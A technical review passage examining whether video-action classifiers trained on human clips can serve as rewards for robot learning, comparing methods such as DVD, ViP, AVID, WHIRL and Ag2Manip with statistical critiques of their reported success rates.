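They tested ViP on DVD's three target tasks in four versions of the scene, without training the similarity on any robot clips:

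| Method | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 23 |
| Policy run directly on the human clip's vector | 20 |
| DVD's score, with a video-predicting planner | 37 |
| DVD's score, with the library | 61 |
| ViP's own similarity, with the library | 71 |

The encoder has the same design as the one in Concept2Robot and DVD and learned from the same labels. "Unseen" in the paper's title therefore means that the robot had no labelled recordings of the task, although the encoder's training data included thousands of labelled recordings of people performing the same actions.

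Another of their experiments suggests that this exposure matters. They trained DVD's comparison network on labelled robot clips and used its score both in the planner and with the library. The library led the planner by 18 points (73% to 55%) when the robot clips showed the target tasks, and by 12 (57% to 45%) when they showed other tasks. Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to their method's greater reliance on human videos of the target tasks.

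The gap between 37% and 61% matters more for measuring coverage. Both figures use DVD's kind of score, trained without robot clips, but they differ in how the robot finds a motion to execute. The planner scores short stretches of predicted video, while the library contains complete recordings of real robot motions. A task may look uncovered only because the search was poor, so a coverage figure describes a reward together with the search method used.

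#### One label can hide several tasks

In a simulated kitchen, Chane-Sane and colleagues had the robot open a hinged door, a sliding door and a microwave. All three fall under "Opening something". For comparison, they also had the policy follow a randomly chosen recording, and one that they knew showed the right task. With the left-hand camera, the success rates in percent were:

| Recording chosen | Hinged door | Sliding door | Microwave |
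|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 23 | 30 | 14 |
| By similarity to the human clip | 69 | 42 | 25 |
| Known to show the right task | 83 | 99 | 43 |

Given the right recording, the robot opened the sliding door almost every time, so the low success rate of 42% comes from the matching. The robot struggled to open the microwave even with the right recording, so the policy also contributed to the failures there. With the right-hand camera and matching, it opened the microwave only 7% of the time, slightly less than with a random choice. Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute the poor matching to the labels, which encourage the network to group all clips of opening together, whatever the object.

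Yang and colleagues found an even larger difference within one label. Policies trained on the class score pushed a box onto a book about 91% of the time but a cup onto a book only 18% of the time. The cup task was feasible, since policies trained on the team's own reward succeeded at it 70% of the time. If "pushing something onto something" were counted as one action, whether it was covered would depend on which object was tested.

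### How to report coverage

A report on coverage should first list the tasks considered, name the object in each, and explain why any task was left out. It should then give results for each task, as Yang and colleagues do for their 68, over several training runs and at more than one success threshold. Each task also needs its own random baseline, because the chance of succeeding by accident was 9% for the faucet and 32% for the cup.

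Beating random actions doesn't prove that the robot followed the instruction. Chen and colleagues report that the class score did particularly well at pushing the cup away because the robot often did so whichever task they named. A wrong-instruction control detects this. Let $s_{ij}$ be the rate at which the robot satisfies the success measure for task j when it receives the instruction for task i, and let $b_j$ be the rate for random actions. A suitable score for task j is

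$$c_j = s_{jj} - \max\Big(b_j,\ \max_{i\neq j} s_{ij}\Big)$$

This is the success rate with the right instruction minus the best rate achieved without it. Suppose a robot nearly always pushes the cup, with these invented rates in percent:

| Instruction | Drawer closed | Faucet turned | Cup pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 22 | 10 | 58 |
| Turn the faucet | 19 | 12 | 61 |
| Push the cup | 18 | 9 | 60 |

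The cup task's score $c_j$ is −1, because the robot pushes the cup just as often when the instruction is to turn the faucet. The task looks well covered when compared with the random rates of 20, 9 and 32, because it is 28 points above chance. The drawer and the faucet each score 2.

In a simulator, the control needs no extra trials because a program can check every trial against all the success measures. Overlap between related tasks should not count against the reward. For example, a robot that correctly closes a drawer also succeeds at "pushing the drawer". With many tasks, the highest wrong-instruction rate will be somewhat too high by chance, so the final figures should come from fresh trials.

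When someone can pick out a correct motion by hand, running it shows how much of a failure is due to the robot and how much to the reward, as it did for the sliding door. The report should also list whether the data for each trained part of the system included the target action, the target object and the robot, and whether those clips had labels, because a single word such as "unseen" doesn't specify all of this.

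The number of tasks tested also matters. Even if a robot learned all three tasks in a random sample, the share of learnable tasks could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise that lower limit to 86%.

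## Finding out whether the reward survives the change from human to robot video

A success rate can show that a reward failed on a robot, but not which difference between human and robot video caused the failure. Robot clips differ from Something-Something clips in several ways at once. A classifier might work well with a metal gripper but fail because the camera hangs from the ceiling. In that case the engineer should move the camera, which takes much less work than collecting robot clips for training.

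### Taking the visual domain gap apart

*ImMimic* (2025), a paper on robots that imitate human video, separates the visual gap, which is the difference in appearance, from the action gap, which covers differences in movement, joint limits, size and how a task is carried out. A robot that looks more human may still have a larger action gap. *ImMimic* reports that simple grippers generally have a smaller action gap than robot hands with several fingers. An action classifier is exposed to both gaps because it processes appearance and motion together.

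| Change | What the classifier may have relied on | How the failure would look |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper for hand | Skin, fingers, the shape of a grasp | Labels that involve a tool score high, such as "pushing something with something" |
| Camera angle | The views from which people usually film their own hands | The score barely changes when the object moves along the line of sight |
| Colours and background | Ordinary rooms and tabletops | The score changes when only the tabletop does |
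| Layout | One main object near the middle of the picture | The robot performs the right action on the wrong object |
| Simulated or predicted frames | Texture, shadows, sharp edges where hand and object meet | An object that dissolves into a blur scores as if it had moved |
| Clip speed | Complete actions that last about four seconds | A slow push scores as "holding" or "touching" |

The middle column is guesswork, but an engineer can check most of it in a simulator. The engineer can record a few hundred motions, use the success measure to label each as a success or a failure, and render the same motions again with a single change. Since the motions are identical, any difference in the classifier's scores comes from the change in the picture. To test clip speed, the engineer only needs to drop or repeat frames.

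Camera angle needs extra care because it can change which label is correct. In the label "Pushing something from left to right", the direction is the one seen in the image, so a camera on the far side of the table records the same push as right to left. If the score for "left to right" then drops, the classifier is working properly and the engineer has used the wrong label.

A planner only needs good motions to score higher than bad ones, so a better way to compare renderings than the average score is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher. Suppose three successes score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08, and three failures score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The success scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs. If a new tabletop divided every score by ten, that count would stay at 8. If a new camera angle changed the scores to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02 for the successes and 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01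 for the failures, the count would fall to 5, only slightly better than chance.

### Why the probability hides an unfamiliar clip

One might expect a classifier to give low probabilities to a clip unlike anything in its training data. The softmax does not guarantee this. Suppose there are three labels, and a clear human clip of closing a drawer has logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose a robot clip fits none of the labels and has logits of −3, −4 and −5. Its probabilities are also 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding any constant c to all the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels:

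$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_k$$

Here c is −5. A robot that finds the second clip would earn the same reward as one that closes the drawer.

An engineer can look for such cases by comparing the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits with its usual range on human test clips. It is 2.41 for the human clip and −2.59 for the robot clip. A value far outside the range is a warning, but a value inside it is weak evidence that the clip is familiar, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't require unfamiliar clips to have low logits. An unfamiliar robot clip could have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which would also give 2.41.

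The opposite error is also possible, where the classifier recognises the action but the probability stays low. Canberk, in *State of Video Understanding Models as Robot Task Verifiers*, an unpublished and undated report, suspects that a robot arm activates the labels for tool use, since it looks more like an implement than a hand. The tool label then takes probability away from the plain one. In this invented case, the robot pushes an object properly in one clip and only nudges it in the other:

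| Robot clip | Logit, "pushing something" | Logit, "pushing something with something" | Logit, another label | Probability of "pushing something" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper push | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Nudge | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |

The logit for pushing clearly separates the two clips, but the probabilities are almost equal because the gripper is in firmer contact during the proper push, which also raises the logit for the tool label. Using the raw logit as the reward would fix this case, but it would also remove the competition between labels. In the earlier example, that competition kept the robot from putting the box beside the bottle instead of behind it. An engineer could instead leave only the tool labels out of the softmax, which would keep the competition between the remaining labels.

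### New scenes in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested DVD in four versions of their simulated table. The second had new colours, the third also had a new camera position, and the fourth also had the objects in new places. They trained DVD on 120 robot clips of each of the three target tasks, so only the scenes were new. Adding human clips to the training raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. The gain remained when nine of the human tasks were unrelated to the targets.

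An ordinary validation test would have favored the robot-only version, even though it did worse when the scene changed. On held-out clips like those each version was trained on, the robot-only version was right 99% of the time and the version with 12 human tasks 89%. The robot-only version had an easier test, since it had only three tasks to tell apart, in familiar scenes.

Chane-Sane and colleagues report DVD's success rates for each scene and add their own runs of DVD with less robot data. The rates below are percentages averaged over the three tasks. ViP is their library-based method.

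| Scene | Random actions | DVD, robot clips of the target tasks | DVD, robot clips of other tasks | DVD, no robot clips | ViP, no robot clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 65 | 55 | 43 | 80 |
| New colours | 25 | 62 | 51 | 44 | 78 |
| New colours and camera | 22 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 71 |
| New colours, camera and layout | 18 | 40 | 35 | 27 | 57 |

The colours made little difference to any version. Moving the camera lowered the rates by 7 to 13 points, and changing the layout lowered them by 3 to 14. Part of the fall from 65% to 40% must come from the scenes themselves, not from their being unfamiliar. The rewards in the last two columns had no robot clips from any scene, so the original table was as new to them as the other three, yet they fell by 16 and 23 points. The later scenes may be harder to act in, as the falling random rate suggests, or harder to judge from the new camera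 position. A change of layout was also not entirely new to DVD, because half of its robot clips came from a rearranged version of the original table.

Robot clips of the target tasks added 22 points in the original scene, 18 with new colours, 21 with the new camera and 13 with the new layout. The clips came from the original colours and camera, so what DVD learned from them carried over well to the changed scenes. Chen and colleagues also report that performance fell only slightly when they cut the robot clips from 120 to 20 per task.

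### The unaltered classifier in the same scenes

Chen and colleagues also ran their planner with the unaltered Concept2Robot classifier, which had never been trained on robot clips, using its class score for the target task as the reward. Averaged over the four scenes, DVD with six human tasks beat the best alternative by more than 20 points, with this classifier among the alternatives. DVD led the next-best method by over 40 points for the drawer and about 30 for the faucet.

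The classifier's good result on the cup came from a robot that often pushed the cup away whatever the task. The classifier must have ranked many of the same motions near the top under the labels for closing, moving to the right and moving away from the camera. It could confuse closing with pushing away, because a person who shuts a drawer often moves a hand away from the camera. That doesn't explain the faucet, which turns sideways. Perhaps the cup's motion was the most visible one on the table, and the classifier gave a higher score to any clip in which something clearly moved. Comparing the three class scores on one set of recorded motions would test this. If the same cup push came first under all three labels, the fault would lie in the classifier, not the planner.

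DVD's lead probably came mostly from its robot clips, so it doesn't show that comparing two clips is better than classifying one. Unlike the classifier, DVD had robot clips of the tasks in the test. When Chane-Sane and colleagues removed them, DVD's average fell from 55% to 37%, a loss almost as large as its lead. Chen and colleagues also attribute the lead to the robot clips. Later work tries to do without such clips. *Human2Bot*, for instance, alters human clips to resemble simulated scenes.

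Yang and colleagues come closer to testing one change at a time. They trained policies on the class score in the Concept2Robot simulator, then trained again after only moving the camera or only adding objects. The table gives success rates in percent before and after each change, for the class score and for their own reward.

| Change | Task | Class score | Reward of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
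| Camera moved | Push box from left to right | 91 → 86 | 86 → 91 |
| Camera moved | Push box onto book | 91 → 54 | 93 → 81 |
| Camera moved | Move book up | 95 → 89 | 99 → 97 |
| Camera moved | Move book down | 100 → 95 | 100 → 100 |
| Objects added | Push box from left to right | 91 → 37 | 86 → 66 |
| Objects added | Push box onto book | 91 → 39 | 93 → 61 |
| Objects added | Move box away from box | 97 → 53 | 97 → 99 |
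| Objects added | Move box closer to box | 90 → 71 | 87 → 91 |

Each rate comes from 100 trials, so a fall of five or six points could be chance, but the 37-point fall could not. It occurred on the only one of the four moved-camera tasks in which the box has to end up on top of another object. The other reward, which serves as a control, lost 12 points on the same task, so the new camera angle probably made the task somewhat harder for the policy as well. The remaining 25 points are a rough estimate of the harm to the class score.

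The choice of camera can also hurt the policy in Chane-Sane and colleagues' kitchen. Even when the robot had a recording of the right task to follow, its success rate with the microwave fell from 43% with the left-hand camera to 27% with the right-hand one.

Extra objects hurt performance far more, but the cause may not be the visual difference between human and robot video. The template doesn't specify the object, so a robot that pushes the wrong one should get a high class score but still fail the success measure. Finding out would require watching the failed attempts or checking which object moved. If the robot pushed the wrong object cleanly across the table, a reward that names the object might help, but more realistic video wouldn't.

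### Twenty trials on a real robot

Chen and colleagues then tested DVD on a real arm, a WidowX200. They trained it on 80 robot clips of closing something and 80 of pushing something to the right, recorded in a scene with a file cabinet. For the test, they replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. The robot had to close the kitchen door completely, a familiar action in a new scene, or push a tissue box to the left, a new task in the new scene. Each count is out of 20 trials, and the intervals are for the door task.

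| Reward | Door closed | 95% interval | Box pushed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5 | 11–47% | 5 |
| Concept2Robot's classifier | 4 | 8–42% | not tested |
| DVD, robot clips only | 5 | 11–47% | 6 |
| DVD, with 2 human tasks | 7 | 18–57% | 7 |
| DVD, with 6 human tasks | 13 | 43–82% | 14 |
| DVD, with 9 human tasks | 9 | 26–66% | 11 |
| DVD, with 12 human tasks | 10 | 30–70% | 9 |

The intervals are not in the paper. They come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. With n trials, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96, the limits are

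$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 successes in 20, p is 0.25 and the limits are 0.11 and 0.47. For 13 in 20 they are 0.43 and 0.82.

The two intervals overlap slightly, but the rates could still differ. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. If the two rewards were equally good, it gives about a 2.5% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 5 and 13. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference, because 13 is the best result from four versions with human clips, and the best of several results tends to be partly due to luck.

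Pooling the results of the versions trained with human clips avoids singling out the best one. Over both tasks, the versions with six, nine and twelve human tasks succeeded in 66 of 120 trials (55%), while the robot-only version succeeded in 11 of 40 (28%). A gap this large would arise by chance in well under 1% of such experiments. Human clips almost certainly helped these networks on these two tasks, but more trials of the same networks couldn't show how much the result would vary with new training runs.

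The counts can't show that six human tasks are better than nine. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as wide as 13 to 9 would still turn up about a third of the time. An experiment needs about 170 trials of each version to distinguish a true rate of 65% from one of 50% four times in five. With 20 trials and a baseline of 25%, a better reward needs a true rate of about 68% to be detected that often.

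The 4 successes in 20 trials with the unaltered classifier are not evidence that it beat random actions. But the interval extends to 42%, so the classifier could have been moderately useful even though these trials didn't show it.

### Did the classifier get a fair test?

Shao and colleagues' Concept2Robot scored complete videos of motions the arm had already made. Chen and colleagues had the classifier score a network's predicted video, which can be blurred, and their planner worked in short stretches. In simulation, each trial had three stretches of 20 steps. On the real robot, the plan was only 10 steps long, although the classifier had learned from complete human actions. The real-robot test therefore changed the arm, the scene, the sharpness of the frames and the length of the clip all at once, so the score of 4 out of 20 can't be attributed to any one of them.

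Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They used the same planner for every reward to make the comparison fair. They expected the choice of planner not to affect how the rewards compare, but didn't test this with another planner. Their expectation is reasonable if predicted video harms all rewards about equally. Like the classifier, DVD was trained without predicted clips, and the two encoders have the same design. But DVD's comparison network had already adjusted to robot footage, so it may have tolerated blur better than the classifier, which may already have been near the limit of what it could handle.

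Two later experiments address this question, but neither gives clear evidence. Yang and colleagues reran the new-task test and scored whole 60-frame predictions, because they suspected that cutting a motion into three parts distorts the scores. With this planner, the class score beat random actions and most versions of DVD, so the classifier can still be useful on predicted video. However, DVD had no robot clips of the target tasks in that comparison, so it may have done worse because of the missing clips and not the planner.

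Chane-Sane and colleagues used their library of recordings instead of predicted video. In one variant, they compared the recordings with a human clip using features from a Something-Something classifier, without training the features on robot clips or adapting them for comparing videos. The robot succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 23% for random actions. This is good evidence that the features of a classifier trained only on videos of people keep some useful information about robot clips. However, they tested the features and not the class score, and ViP's controller also differs from Chen and colleagues' planner.

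The features also change with the kind of body in the clip, so their policy failed when it ran directly on a human clip's vector. A reward can still work on robot video in a limited sense, by ranking robot clips in roughly the right order, even if human and robot clips of the same task have quite different vectors.

Singh and Liao also succeeded with the unaltered class score in Concept2Robot's own simulator, which shows that neither a gripper nor computer-generated frames are enough to make the classifier useless. To test the objection directly, researchers could score the recorded and predicted videos of 100 motions with both DVD and the classifier, then compare each method's two rankings. If the classifier's ranking changed much more than DVD's, the planner would have biased the comparison.

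### A stronger classifier on robot clips

The Concept2Robot classifier dates from 2020, so it may have failed only because the network is old. Canberk tested a stronger one, VideoMAE, a transformer that takes 16 frames and gives probabilities for the same 174 labels. He programmed a simulated arm to push or grasp objects, with small random variations so that some attempts failed, and recorded each attempt from five cameras. He computed the correlation between success and the classifier's output, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The table shows this correlation for three of the cameras, first using the raw logit and then, after the slash, the probability. iGibson and MuJoCo are simulators.

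| Task | Low camera | Right camera | Top camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp banana, iGibson | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Push banana, iGibson | 0.71 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.05 | 0.60 / 0.29 |
| Push box, iGibson | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Grasp banana, MuJoCo, dark wood | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Grasp banana, MuJoCo, light wood | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.43 / 0.49 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
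| Grasp banana, MuJoCo, white | 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.87 is high for a classifier that learned only from people, and it suggests that the gripper need not be the main obstacle. Camera position matters a lot, since the same grasps give 0.87 from one side and 0.05 from above. Canberk says the low camera faced the arm's movement almost at a right angle, so the movement filled more of the picture, and he suggests this as a rule for placing cameras. The rule held less well in MuJoCo, where the low camera was the best of the five on only one of three backgrounds. The background also mattered, as replacing dark wood with light wood raised the low camera's correlation for the probability from 0.14 to 0.65.

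The report recommends the raw logit over the probability, in line with the suspicion about tool labels. In iGibson, the logit had the higher correlation from every camera. But on the light and white backgrounds in MuJoCo, the probability did better from all three cameras in the table, so the advice doesn't hold generally. On dark wood, the two correlations are identical for every camera, which looks more like a copying error than a result. The text names the left camera as the best in MuJoCo, but the right one does better in the tables. Since Canberk doesn't give the number of clips, the smaller differences deserve little weight.

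He also varied which part of the attempt the classifier received. Sixteen frames spread over the whole grasp gave a correlation of 0.87. Taking the highest score among several windows ending late in the attempt gave 0.71 or 0.73, possibly because a failed grasp then has several chances to score high by accident.

These attempts were scripted, and no robot learned from the scores. A policy in training could fail in ways the script never produced, so a high correlation is a reason to try the reward but doesn't prove it will work. Choosing the camera by its correlation also requires a success measure, at least for a set of test clips.

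Newer studies of action recognisers test related changes without robots. *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* (2025) trained models on some detailed actions and tested them on others within the same broad actions. On the unfamiliar ones, accuracy was lower for the detailed action than for the broad one, by 7.9 points on clips from Something-Something and by 19.1 on computer-generated clips with controlled objects and backgrounds. Like those generated clips, a simulated robot scene has few clues in its surroundings. A class score may therefore be more reliable for telling a push from a lift than a push onto a book from a push off it.

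In *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026), 22 participants named the action correctly in 99% of ordinary videos, and in 84% and 79% of two kinds of video that kept the motion but removed the normal appearance of people and scenes. People can evidently identify many actions from motion alone, so a gripper's unfamiliar look doesn't rule out recognition in principle.

*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* compares what two copies of a video model learn, one from pairs of human clips and one from pairs of robot clips. The researchers fitted the human-trained copy's features to the robot-trained copy's on half of the test clips, then checked how often they could match the remaining clips between the two. They succeeded for 76% of human clips and 60% of robot clips, compared with 21% and 19% for the original model, which had neither kind of training. Much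 of what the model learned from people therefore also applied to robots, but the fitting step used robot clips, which an unaltered classifier never gets.

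## Making human and robot video more alike for the reward

When a reward model fails on robot clips, an engineer can train it on some robot clips or edit the videos so that hands and grippers look more alike. An edit can turn the person into a robot, erase both the person and the robot, or paint a robot arm over the human one. These methods need very different amounts of robot data, and each introduces its own errors.

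### Adding robot clips to the training data

In changed scenes, DVD does almost as well with 20 or 40 robot clips per target task as with 120. Chen and colleagues show this only in a graph, so the exact drop in performance is unclear.

Collecting even 20 clips takes some work. For the real robot, the researchers wrote a script that performed each training task and added random noise to every movement. Such a script can already do the task in that scene, so the clips are worth collecting only if the reward will be used for other scenes or tasks. The comparison covers other scenes, but it doesn't show that 20 clips are enough for a task that none of them contains.

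Such a small number of robot clips can make a difference because of how Chen and colleagues sample them. Each of the three clips in a triplet has a 50% chance of being a robot clip, if the task has any. Suppose there are 1,500 human clips for each of six tasks and 120 robot clips for each of three of those tasks, so that robot clips make up 4% of the collection. If every clip were equally likely to be drawn, only about 7% of the same-task pairs would match a person with a robot, and those pairs train the network to ignore the difference in body. With 20 robot clips per task, the share would fall to about 1%. Under the 50% rule, it is about 38% in both cases.

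Balanced sampling repeats each robot clip many times. DVD trains on 576,000 triplets, half of which have a robot clip as the anchor, so each clip is the anchor about 800 times if there are 360 robot clips and 4,800 times if there are 60. Random rotation, cropping and trimming make the repeats less alike, but they don't add a new camera or a new way of closing the drawer. Balancing also puts more robot clips among the non-matches for tasks that only people performed, which strengthens the shortcut of giving every robot clip a low score for those tasks.

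Yang and colleagues also train on robot clips, and they add learned prompts for the human and robot domains.

### Translating people into robots

*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) translates images of a person doing a task into images of a robot doing it. It uses CycleGAN, an existing method that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs, so nobody has to film a person and a robot in the same pose.

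CycleGAN trains a network G that turns human images into robot images and a network F that does the reverse. Two discriminators learn to tell real images from translated ones, and G and F learn to fool them. This alone would let G produce any convincing robot picture, whatever the person was doing, so CycleGAN adds a penalty for failing to recover the original:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - F(G(x))\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - G(F(y))\rVert_1$$

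Here x is a human image, y is a robot image, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The penalty discourages G from discarding information, but it doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Suppose half the images in each collection show an open drawer and half show a closed one. If G closed every open drawer and opened every closed one, and F undid this, the penalty would be zero and the images could look real, but the reward would be backwards. Such a swap is unlikely because networks tend to preserve an image's layout, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

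AVID uses only a few of the translated frames, those from moments when a stage of the task is complete, such as when the cup is in the coffee machine. A user marks these moments in the human videos. For each stage, a classifier learns to distinguish the translated images of that moment from other robot images, and the logarithm of its probability is the reward. When the probability passes 0.8, the robot asks a person to confirm success with a key press. A rejected image becomes a negative example, which corrects false positives, and a confirmed one becomes a new positive example. The classifier starts with translated images as its positives, so if most of the negatives are real robot images, it could separate the two by the flaws of translation and ignore the cup. Confirmed images help prevent this because they are positives from the real robot.

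Smith and colleagues tested AVID on a real arm. Training it to make coffee took 20 minutes of filming people, about 180 minutes of robot time and 131 key presses. The robot then completed the task in 8 of 10 trials without help. For the last stage, it only had to bring the gripper within 5 centimetres above the button, where a programmed movement could press it. The robot also took a cup from a closed drawer in 7 of 10 trials. A policy that copied demonstrations recorded on the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at making coffee and 4 of 10 at retrieving the cup.

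The translations had visible faults, including a displaced gripper and a deformed cup. A version that learned from whole translated videos never completed either task, but it also lacked AVID's stages and retries, so the faults may not be the main cause of its failure. The larger drawback is that Smith and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN for each task. They report a first attempt at sharing one between the two tasks, and note that the drawer translator could also be used for putting the cup back.

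To use a class score as the reward, F would have to turn each robot attempt into a human-looking clip before the classifier scored it, because the classifier was trained on videos of people. CycleGAN trains F anyway, but Smith and colleagues use only G, which translates in the opposite direction. Running F on every attempt would be riskier than translating a few demonstrations once, because a robot in training could find motions that F mistranslates into successes.

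### Making translation errors matter less

*Learning by Watching* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2021) translates a single human video into robot video, then reduces each frame to a few keypoints, which are positions in the image. If the translation smears a texture, many pixels change, but the positions of the arm and the object may stay the same.

The keypoint detector learns without labels by rebuilding one video frame from another. It can copy image features only around the keypoints, which pushes the keypoints towards whatever moved. The translator is MUNIT, a relative of CycleGAN that separates an image's content from its style. It combines the content of a human frame with the style of a robot frame.

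Write $z_t$ for the robot's keypoints at step t and $z^E_i$ for those in frame i of the translated video. The reward is a weighted sum of two terms:

$$r_1 = -\min_p \lVert z_t - z^E_p\rVert,\qquad r_2 = -\min_q \lVert (z_{t+1}-z_t)-(z^E_{q+1}-z^E_q)\rVert$$

$r_1$ is highest when the robot's keypoints match some frame of the demonstration, and $r_2$ is highest when their movement matches some step of it. Neither term requires the robot to match the frames in order. If the demonstration begins with a short pause, a robot that copies the first frame and stays there gets the maximum reward of zero on both terms. The policies evidently did more than stay still, but the formula would be a poor choice for a video with long pauses.

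Xiong and colleagues compared this reward with two others on five simulated tasks. One was a classifier trained on real images of the robot at the goal. The other, AVID-m, was their reimplementation of AVID's reward with a different learning algorithm. The table gives success rates in percent over ten test episodes.

| Reward | Expert videos per task | Reach | Push | Slide | Close drawer | Make coffee |
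|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on robot goal images | 35 robot | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| AVID-m | 15 human | 100 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Learning by Watching | 1 human | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The drawer result of 80% against 70% is a difference of one success in ten episodes. In the sliding task, the robot has to push a puck so that it glides to a target beyond the arm's reach. The lead over AVID-m there, 8 successes to none, is too large to be chance.

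Keypoints probably explain only part of the advantage. The classifier trained on real robot images had no translation errors, yet it reached only 30% in sliding. An image of the puck at the target doesn't show how hard to push it, whereas the keypoint reward follows the whole motion. The harm from translation is clearer in the two classifiers' averages over the five tasks, 70% with real images and 50% with translated ones, although the classifier trained on real images also had more than twice as many videos. Xiong and colleagues found that AVID-m's translations lost a red cube, which keypoints cannot restore, and showed the robot in a pose that didn't match the person's.

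The method also needs more data than the single human video. For each task, the translator and keypoint detector needed between 1,220 and 4,007 frames of the robot moving at random, plus 398 to 1,056 human frames. Random motion is easy to collect because nobody has to make the robot succeed, but each task needs a new collection. The person's arm must also hold roughly the poses a robot arm would, and Xiong and colleagues expect one video to generalize poorly to new scenes.

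### Erasing both the hand and the robot

If the reward depends on what happens to an object, such as a drawer, the person and the robot can be removed from the videos. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (Bahl, Gupta and Pathak, 2022) does this with a method called WHIRL. One network marks the pixels of the person or robot, and another fills them with background copied from other frames, a step called inpainting. An action-recognition model then turns each edited video into a vector, and the robot tries to minimise the distance between its vector and the person's.

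On real kitchen furniture, the robot succeeded 83% of the time with drawers and 92% with doors. Without the erasing step, the rates were 47% and 53%, little better than the robot's first attempts. Bahl and colleagues suspect that the recognition model then focused too much on the arms. They also compared erasing with a CycleGAN representation, using a learning algorithm that didn't let the robot practise. With drawers, the robot succeeded 47% of the time with erasing and 23% with CycleGAN. With doors, it succeeded 30% of the time with either method.

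*VIEW* (2024) reports worse results with WHIRL's reward. The robot sometimes got a high exploration reward without moving the object, and the reward barely rose between grasping the object and finishing the task. *VIEW* proposes a competing reward, but WHIRL's formula makes the first fault plausible. The exploration reward is the largest difference between any two frames of an attempt, so a single badly filled frame can produce a high value.

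WHIRL compares two videos edited in the same way, but an unaltered action classifier has been trained on human clips with the hands visible. If an engineer erased the gripper from the robot's video, the classifier would have to label a clip of a drawer closing by itself, which is unlike anything in Something-Something. The classifier would need retraining on human clips with the hands erased.

In *Ag2Manip*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) erased people from kitchen videos and trained an image encoder on them so that frames close together in time get similar vectors. The current image also omits the robot, and the reward increases as this image becomes more similar to a picture of the goal. During learning, *Ag2Manip* replaces the robot's arm with a free-floating sphere that can attach to objects, and afterwards it converts the sphere's path into arm movements.

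The experiments covered 24 simulated tasks with nine runs each. R3M, an encoder trained on video that still contains hands, is the baseline. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Franka Kitchen | ManiSkill | PartManip | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 6.7 | 8.3 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Ag2Manip without the sphere | 65.6 | 25.0 | 31.5 | 43.5 |
| Ag2Manip without reward shaping | 73.3 | 54.2 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
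| Ag2Manip, complete | 88.9 | 65.3 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

Li and colleagues credit the erasing step with the rise in success rate from 11.1% to 43.5%. But they never tested the method with only that step removed, and reward shaping may account for some of the rise. About three quarters of the additional successes come from the simulated kitchen, which most resembles the training videos. The gain in PartManip is nine percentage points.

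A test without any robot learning is better evidence. The researchers took 72 expert attempts and measured whether frames became more similar to the goal during each attempt. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if similarity always increased, was 0.74 for Ag2Manip and 0.47 for R3M. Both used the same type of network and the same source videos. All the attempts were successful, so the test doesn't show whether the reward stays low when the robot fails.

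#### Tasks that depend on the hand

Erasing the hand or robot from a video can also erase the evidence of what it did. Ag2Manip never learned to press a button, and Li and colleagues attribute this to how little the picture changes. With the finger erased, almost nothing in the clip shows whether the robot pressed the button. Similarly, "Poking something so lightly that it doesn't move" becomes a clip in which nothing happens. Pushing and pulling a box from left to right can move it in the same way, so the main difference is which side the hand is on. If the task is to hold a knife by the handle, erasing the hand removes the grip that defines success.

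*Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (Chang, Prakash and Gupta, 2023) uses two images, one of the scene with the hand removed and the background filled in, and one of the hand alone. For a reward, it simplifies the second image to keep the hand's location but not its human appearance. A robot's gripper can be simplified in the same way.

An object-detection test suggests why it helps to use both the original frame and the one with the hand filled in. With up to ten guesses per type of object, a standard detector found 27% of the objects people were handling in the original frames, 25% with the hand blacked out and 28% with it filled in. Using the original and filled-in frames together raised this to 41%. With only one guess, the filled-in frames gave 16% and the combination 17%, so the benefit depends on allowing several guesses.

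Filling in the scene behind the arm well is slow. Chang and colleagues' model takes 13.6 seconds per image, or about 11 minutes for a 49-frame episode. That is tolerable for a few hundred attempts on a real robot but far too slow for Concept2Robot's 100,000 episodes. A simulator can avoid this step by rendering the scene without the arm.

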